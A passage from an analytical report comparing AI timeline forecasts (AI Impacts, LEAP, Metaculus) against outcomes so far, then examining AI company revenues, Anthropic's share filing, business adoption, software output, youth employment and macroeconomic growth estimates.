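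The main question in the AI Impacts survey concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption and to assume that science continues without major disruption. No later event settles the question, so AI Impacts can't score the answers.

The published date also differs from the typical researcher's date because it comes from an average of probability curves. In the 2023 edition of its survey, AI Impacts asked half the respondents when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90%,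 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the pooled date is 2042, although two of the three think a later date is more likely. Taking the median of the three curves would give a later date. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting and combining the curves require judgement calls.

### Where the spread comes from

| Forecast | Date of answers | 50% date |
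|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (about 1,800 forecasters) | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI (about 1,900 forecasters) | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, AGI | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, AGI | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations automatable | December 2024 | 2098 |

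The two Metaculus forecasts were made at the same time but their dates are four years apart, so most of the difference probably comes from the harder tests, most likely the robot. Current flagship models should do well on SAT maths, which suggests that the 2028 date partly reflects how long it will take someone to run all four tests on one system.

Wording has a much larger effect in the AI Impacts survey. Researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 56 years after they could do every task, a gap more than twice as long as the whole range from 2028 to 2050. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

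LEAP's condition matters too. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of that by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. (This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.)

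Differences in definition don't fully explain the gap, however. HLMI is harder than LEAP's AGI in most respects, because it includes physical work, covers every task rather than 90% of them, and has to be cheaper than people. Yet AI Impacts' respondents put it eight years earlier, in a survey taken well before LEAP's. LEAP's requirement for a commercial product and a majority vote could add a few years, but the remaining difference must come from who answered, how they were asked or how the answers were combined. Only LEAP allows a clean comparison between groups, because its experts and superforecasters answered the same question. Their forecasts differed by three years.

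Individuals disagree by more than that. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts account for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Even so, the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of the AI companies' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

### A 23% that isn't a probability

LEAP described three scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises reading such answers as ordinary probabilities.

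Forecasters with very different beliefs can both answer 23% to this question. One might think rapid progress has a 23% chance and that everyone would recognise it. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of panellists to call it rapid. Still, the institute can use a later vote to score forecasts about something nobody measures officially. LEAP's AGI question avoids most of the confusion because forecasters give the probability that a majority agrees, though the result still depends on what panellists will say.

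*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) also objects that even the slowest of the three scenarios describes something close to AGI by 2030. Someone who expects much less has no scenario to choose.

### Checking the short-range forecasts

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts have reached their target dates or are close to them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his forecasts as a LEAP panellist with those of the other groups and with what happened. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

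| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
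| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | Most panellists about 4% | 5.7% |

The first forecast was for December, so it could still prove wrong even if it looks accurate now. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, while the survey was still open, and that model alone raised the record from 1.5 hours to just over three. Naam and the AI Futures forecasters put the same model at about four hours, which would already exceed all three medians. If the 80% horizon has grown since May at only half the pace METR reported in November, it is now about six hours, which is what Todd had forecast.

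The experts' longer forecast looks much weaker. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Their forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of about seven months from the starting 1.5 hours, close to METR's original trend. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, so a date in 2030 implies 29 to 39 months per doubling. The experts apparently expected growth to continue at its usual pace until December 2026 and then slow by at least a factor of four. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies 10 to 20 months per doubling.

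Some panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as Ord's argument about the cost of reinforcement learning. They may also have expected METR to have trouble measuring a horizon that long. But if the horizon doubles every seven months, it would grow from Mythos Preview's three hours to eight by early 2027.

The LiveCodeBench result is based on very few problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately. According to a note beneath the report, the test had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the 2026 forecast was equivalent to about two. The four leading models before it had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore raised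 the number of problems solved by at least one model only from three to five. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. On a test this small, a score of 33% typically varies by 12 points through chance alone.

The FrontierMath miss is much harder to attribute to chance. Todd forecast a score of 97% for 2030, and models came within three points of that score four years early. Epoch's correction of faulty problems can't account for most of the 62-point error.

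Mathematics may also have produced the largest miss. Todd reports that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the result, and doing so could take several years. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040. A solution in 2026 would be early but consistent with that forecast.

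### Do the errors all run one way?

All but the first forecast in the table were too low. If each of those four had been equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would miss in the same direction by chance one time in eight. But the forecasts aren't independent. Todd says he set many of his numbers halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, because in early 2025 he couldn't tell which would last. That choice alone would make a forecaster too low on almost every question once the faster trend held.

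The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 that both domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on the older benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in a separate survey was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch roughly characterises those respondents as junior AI professionals who expect high-level machine intelligence by 2040. They may have done better because they followed the field closely, or because they already expected fast progress and 2025 happened to bring it.

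Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts underestimated it somewhat less, and that those who were too optimistic were mainly the heads of AI companies. His own forecast of a $225 billion run rate for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He chose which forecasts to review, so his article doesn't score the panel systematically. The record supports raising LEAP's short-range benchmark forecasts, but it is too small to determine how many years to subtract from the forecast date of 2050.

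### Slow on benchmarks, later on everything else

Todd gives two further reasons for his low forecasts. He hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a model gain two points in a year may expect two more the next year, even though it could gain ten. He had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas.

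These mistakes matter less for forecasts of AI's wider effects, because a benchmark score can jump the day a company releases a model, while a business needs time to find uses for the model, check its work and change how people do their jobs. Most panellists expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. Todd expected fast progress and made the same prediction, so its success isn't evidence in favour of the forecasters who expected slower progress.

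LEAP's definition of AGI also makes the forecast date later because it requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI met the standard in 95% of occupations by 2035 but in the rest only by 2050, the date of AGI would be 2050, although most of the economic effect could come much earlier. The panel's other answers fit this reading. Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as electricity, 24% that it will matter as much as agriculture, and 11% that it will matter as much as the rise of humans.

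In their written reasons, panellists also disagree about what present trends mean. In the survey from late 2025, some attributed the AI companies' high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff. If a bubble burst, there would be less money for computation, which is a reason to expect later dates even if the methods keep working.

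People also disagree about what would follow if AI did speed up its own research. For *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about several hypothetical cases. METR notes that some expect such a speed-up to transform the economy, while others doubt the effect would be so dramatic. If the doubters are right, even a rapid sequence of better models might not produce a system that can do every office job.

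### Movement since November 2026

The three sources' dates in the table predate METR's 5 November assessment of Anthropic, so none reflects the evidence that moved the AI Futures forecasters to 2027. LEAP's later surveys turned to other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits, and the survey before it covered major risks. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Their view on this policy does not show when they expect AGI.

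Forecasts had earlier moved towards shorter timelines. AI Impacts' date for HLMI went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. LEAP panellists who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 also slightly raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

A change in the Metaculus median would be harder to interpret, because anyone can join or stop updating their forecast. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that an aggregate forecast can move just because different people are forecasting. LEAP can avoid this by comparing the same people's answers over time, so repeating its AGI question would be the best test of whether METR's findings changed expert opinion.

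AI systems may soon offer another way to get a forecast. Early in 2026, LEAP asked its panel when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound too bullish about AI. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' predictions. By 19 November, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on such questions, and general models were about six months behind. About a year earlier, though, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The AI Futures dates are conditional forecasts, since they assume that nobody slows development down.

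## Revenue, adoption, productivity and jobs

Since 2024 the revenue of the leading AI companies has grown many times over. The share of firms that use AI has grown much more slowly, and researchers have found only limited effects on what firms produce and whom they employ. A forecaster can therefore get very different impressions of AI's economic impact from figures that are all roughly correct.

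### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Companies usually announce a run rate, which is recent revenue annualized. When revenue is growing quickly, the run rate is far higher than the revenue booked over the year. Anthropic booked $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), but about $2.0 billion of that came in the last quarter, a run rate of over $8 billion.

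The figures since 2024 differ in how much support they have:

| Company | Date | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Company's finance chief |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company's finance chief |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Start of 2025 | About $1 billion | Company statement |
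| Anthropic | May 2026 | $47 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About $71 billion | Share filing |
| Anthropic | 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | Share filing |

Sherwood News published OpenAI's first two figures, The Business Times the third and Axios the fourth. OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked about the Axios figure. If the August and September figures are both right, OpenAI's revenue grew by about 75% in under seven weeks. More likely, the two reports used different definitions or the August figure was already out of date, though Anthropic grew almost that fast in the spring, from a smaller base.

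Anthropic's early figures come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which collected the company's own statements. Fortune (2026) also gave $47 billion for May, and Reuters reported the July figure. The last two figures are in Anthropic's IPO filings, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

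### What Anthropic's share listing disclosed

Anthropic published its first filing on 26 October with the third-quarter figures blank and filled them in a week later, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). American rules require full-year accounts to be audited, but part-year accounts normally are not. The $4.59 billion for 2025 is therefore the most reliable figure. The 2026 quarterly figures are less certain, though investors can sue a company that misstates them in a share filing. The run rate is Anthropic's own measure.

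The table combines figures from Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), and a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Subtracting the second quarter from the first half gives the first quarter.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Doubling time at that pace | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
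| First quarter | $4.7 billion | 132% | 2.5 months | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | 2.3 months | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | 5.4 months | −$0.6 billion |

These results support the run rates Anthropic had announced. Second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $46 billion, close to May's run rate of $47 billion. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, slightly below the run rate for the end of September.

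Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter and the company returned to an operating loss, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed a period of weaker quality in Anthropic's models. He wrote that users disliked several versions of Opus, that some avoided Fable because of how Anthropic retains their data, and that GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He thought growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter.

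The run rates fit his account. If Reuters' source was right about July, Anthropic's run rate grew by less than 10% over August and September, then by 14% in October, after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A quarterly average hides this acceleration. At October's pace, revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year, which is at the low end of the range that the AI Futures forecasters use to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

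Anthropic's net loss is much less informative than its revenue. The company reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment. Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though Anthropic spent no money on it.

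Most of Anthropic's real costs are for computing. Computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). But the company has committed to about $900 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing, including $70.7 billion in the year after September. For computing to stay at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $129 billion of revenue that year. Revenue would have to grow about 27% a quarter, well below the third quarter's 47%. This estimate is rough because some of the money may buy assets that last for years.

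Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 on 19 November, and they closed 17% higher on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, although the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October and many investors were worried about an AI bubble.

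OpenAI and Anthropic are still small relative to the economies they sell to. Their combined annualized revenue is about $150 billion, if the September report on OpenAI was right. That is around 0.5% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers outside the US.

### More spending per customer, not many more users

Most of Anthropic's growth came from customers it already had. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Financial Express, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue grew about 13-fold in a year. If both figures cover the same period, those earlier customers account for roughly two-thirds of current revenue.

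Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months, and that nearly half of its revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Companies can count marketplace sales before or after the marketplace takes its cut, so their run rates may not be directly comparable. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules.

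The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses shows AI spreading much more slowly. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. Both percentages come from a question the Bureau introduced in late 2025, which asks about AI use in any business function, including tasks such as writing advertisements or sorting invoices. The earlier question asked only whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. A chart that joins the two series shows a sudden jump that comes mostly from the new wording.

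The Census survey gives a small shop the same weight as a large bank, and it counts a firm as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot for help or the whole company has reorganised its work around AI. It therefore misses most of what drives Anthropic's revenue. The survey is the better guide to how many firms have started using AI, while revenue is better for measuring how heavily the keenest firms use it.

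*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of larger companies published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax was flat at 37%.

This yes-or-no question can miss a real change. A firm whose gain from AI went from 1% of profit to 5% would say yes in both years. Costs could also cancel the benefit, since firms pay for tokens and reorganisation before they save money. Still, if agents quickly paid for themselves, some of the firms that began scaling them should have moved from no to yes. A flat share of yes answers suggests that most of these firms haven't yet profited from agents, or can't tell whether they have.

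### More code, fewer extra releases

Software is the best place to look for effects on output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

Each stage is closer than the last to what users value. Coding activity is the number of changes to the code, a release is a version the developers consider ready, and a download means somebody wanted the program. A company that measured only activity would conclude that its programmers had become nearly three times as productive. Downloads aren't a perfect measure either, since an update can make a program much better for people who already have it. New software also competes for a limited number of users, so downloads could stay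 flat even if the average program improved.

The results give some idea of how much of a gain in code reaches finished products. In the simple model used earlier for Anthropic's code, a 2.8-fold rise in activity and a 1.3-fold rise in releases are consistent with coding making up about a quarter of the job. With the same share, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would raise output about 1.7-fold. That is close to recent estimates of how much AI has sped up the company's research, but the agreement is weak evidence because the 2.8-fold figure is the top of a range and Anthropic's engineers work very differently from the average developer.

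Anthropic's growth is some evidence against the view that AI barely affects output, though revenue per employee isn't the same as productivity. Its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million in a year, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. But Anthropic also spent more than four times as much on computing as a year before, and a company that sells computation can raise its revenue by buying more of it. It also increased its staff by about 170%, which suggests that AI can't yet replace most of its employees.

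### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In their August 2026 update, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The researchers found no widespread displacement of workers.

The 19% is a relative gap. If employment rises from 100 to 110 in less exposed jobs and falls from 100 to 89 in exposed ones, the exposed group ends up 19% below the other but has lost only 11% of its jobs. The missing jobs may also be ones that firms never created, since not hiring beginners is easier than dismissing people.

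AI is a plausible cause because beginners often do the well-defined tasks that models handle best, such as fixing small bugs or answering routine customer questions. More experienced workers rely on knowledge of the firm and its clients, which is harder to put into a prompt.

Remote work could produce the same pattern. People do the jobs most exposed to AI mostly on computers, so they can often work from home. Firms may have found that beginners learn too slowly remotely, or moved junior work to cheaper countries. In the first version of their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by leaving out occupations suited to remote work, and young workers in exposed jobs still did worse. They also used payroll records to compare workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of company-wide problems such as a fall in sales.

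These checks make it unlikely that remote work explains the whole gap, but they don't show how much of the 19% comes from AI. Technology firms had hired very heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then affected the same kinds of job. A firm that overhired might cut its junior programmers and keep its junior accountants, and comparing workers within the firm wouldn't remove that difference. If AI is the main cause, the gap should keep widening as models improve, whereas a gap left over from the pandemic should shrink.

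### Why output lags behind capability

Most jobs combine several kinds of task, and the ones AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. A programmer might spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 30 on planning, testing, reviewing and meetings. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, it takes one hour instead of 10. The week's work then takes 31 hours, so the programmer can do only 1.29 times as much in a 40-hour week.

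Someone also has to check the AI's work. In the last column below, checking takes a fifth of the time that the task used to take by hand, or two hours in this example:

| Share of the job that AI does ten times as fast | Output without extra checking | Output with extra checking |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 2.7 times |

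Gains in output are small at first and grow quickly once AI covers most of the job, so output can lag for a long time even if capability improves steadily. Checking the AI's work reduces output more as AI does more of the job, and cuts it almost in half when AI does 90%.

The table's figures are based on the assumption that people can use the hours they save, but often they have to wait for somebody else. If programmers send twice as many changes to a senior engineer who already has a full day, the changes pile up and the firm releases software no more often than before. The firm then has to hire more reviewers, accept less careful review or let a model do some of the reviewing. This may partly explain why Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a much larger increase in code than in finished software.

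Unreliable models make these problems worse, because people can't tell in advance which results are wrong. If one invoice in a hundred contains an error, a clerk has to check all hundred. Improving accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the errors but barely reduces the time spent checking. That time falls only when the firm trusts the model enough to check just a sample. OpenAI's and Epoch's experience with agents on their own work suggests that models are far from reliable enough for this on most complex tasks.

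Firms also have to reorganise, and this may take the longest. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, many kept the old layout and used one large motor to turn the shafts that drove every machine. The historian Paul David described how the big gains came decades later, after owners built new factories with a motor on each machine. Similarly, a company that gives its staff a chatbot may save some time, but the larger savings probably require different teams, new software and new rules about who is responsible for mistakes.

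AI could spread faster than electricity did because firms don't need new buildings for it, and a model can help write the software that connects it to existing systems. But there is no obvious reason to expect the human parts of the change, such as retraining staff and getting approval from lawyers and regulators, to follow METR's doubling time.

### Cheaper tokens and the cost of a finished task

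Epoch estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Developers achieve this partly by charging less per token and partly by training smaller or more efficient models that match an older flagship.

Customers' bills don't fall at that rate, because customers mostly buy new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models launched in the previous six months, according to a report by Inviu that El Cronista cites. These models cost more than models of equal ability will cost next year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships became a fifth cheaper per token between September and November, but if a model uses 25% more tokens to reason through each task, the cost per task stays the same.

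The cost of checking doesn't fall with the price of tokens at all. If a firm pays for attempts until it gets an acceptable result, the average cost is

cost per finished task = (model's bill + cost of checking) / success rate

This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose an attempt costs $2 in tokens and $20 of somebody's time to check, and half of the attempts succeed. A finished task then costs $44. The table changes one input at a time:

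| Change | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|
| None | $44 |
| Tokens become ten times cheaper | $40 |
| Success rate rises from 50% to 80% | $27.50 |
| Checking takes half as long | $24 |

A 90% fall in the price of tokens reduces the total cost of a finished task by only about 8%, so it makes sense for this firm to pay much more for a better model. If that model succeeded 80% of the time, the firm could pay $15 per attempt instead of $2, and a finished task would still cost slightly less than before. This would help to explain why spending on the newest models keeps growing even though models with last year's abilities are cheap.

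Falling token prices reduce costs more for work that needs little checking. A company that translates millions of product reviews may check almost none of them, so its costs fall nearly as fast as token prices. Cheap models should spread first in work like this, where mistakes do little harm.

Retries also help less on real tasks than the formula assumes, as METR's repeated runs showed, so a person often has to do the job by hand.

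### Two kinds of economic forecast

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on growth by adding up savings on existing tasks. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 4.6% of tasks within ten years and would save 14.4% of the cost of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

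Others used a similar approach with more favourable inputs. An OECD working paper from 2024 put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated in 2025 that AI would make American GDP 1.5% larger by 2035. All three forecasts predate this year's models, and Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks affected by AI now looks low. But even if AI saved 25% of the cost of 20% of all tasks, productivity would rise by only 5% over the decade.

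People who expect rapid automation forecast much larger changes. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also described a possible future in which the economy grows 10% a year and a fifth of people have no work. If growth is normally 2% a year, the economy would be 14% larger after five years under the OECD's upper estimate and 61% larger under Amodei's scenario.

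The disagreement is mostly about invention. The method used by Acemoglu and other economists adds up savings on today's tasks. It leaves out new products and better methods, so it can't predict explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Those who expect rapid automation think AI will do research and find improvements in every other industry. If they are right, the economists' method measures only a minor part of the effect. But if experiments, factories and regulation limit progress, faster research will take years to change the economy, and the method will remain a good guide for longer than the AI companies expect.

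Investors can value Anthropic at $1.4 trillion without expecting 10% growth in the economy. El Cronista calculates that the company would need $280 billion of annual revenue to justify that valuation at five times sales, and $280 billion is less than 1% of American GDP. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's run rate would reach that level in about ten months.

Several figures over the next year or two should fit one view better than the other:

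| Figure | If AI spreads gradually | If rapid automation has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue growth | Falls well below 47% a quarter | Stays near 47% or rises |
| Software releases | Keep lagging far behind code | Start to catch up with code |
| Employment gap in exposed jobs | Stays mostly among beginners | Spreads to experienced workers |
| Firms reporting a profit effect | Stays near 37% or rises slowly | Rises quickly |
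| American productivity growth | Stays within its usual range | Rises several points above it |

Productivity is the broadest of these measures and will probably be the slowest to show AI's effect. Its growth often changes by a percentage point or more from year to year, so a half-point gain from AI could go unnoticed for years. A jump of several points would be obvious within a few quarters. The figures on releases and experienced workers should move earlier, because they cover the jobs that AI has changed most.

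The AI Futures forecasters expect AI to automate research inside the leading companies first, while the rest of the economy could look much the same, so weak economic data in 2027 wouldn't refute their view. Hiring at those companies would be a better test. If Anthropic stopped hiring engineers and researchers though it could afford to, and its models kept improving at least as fast as before, that would be much stronger evidence of automation than another record revenue run rate.
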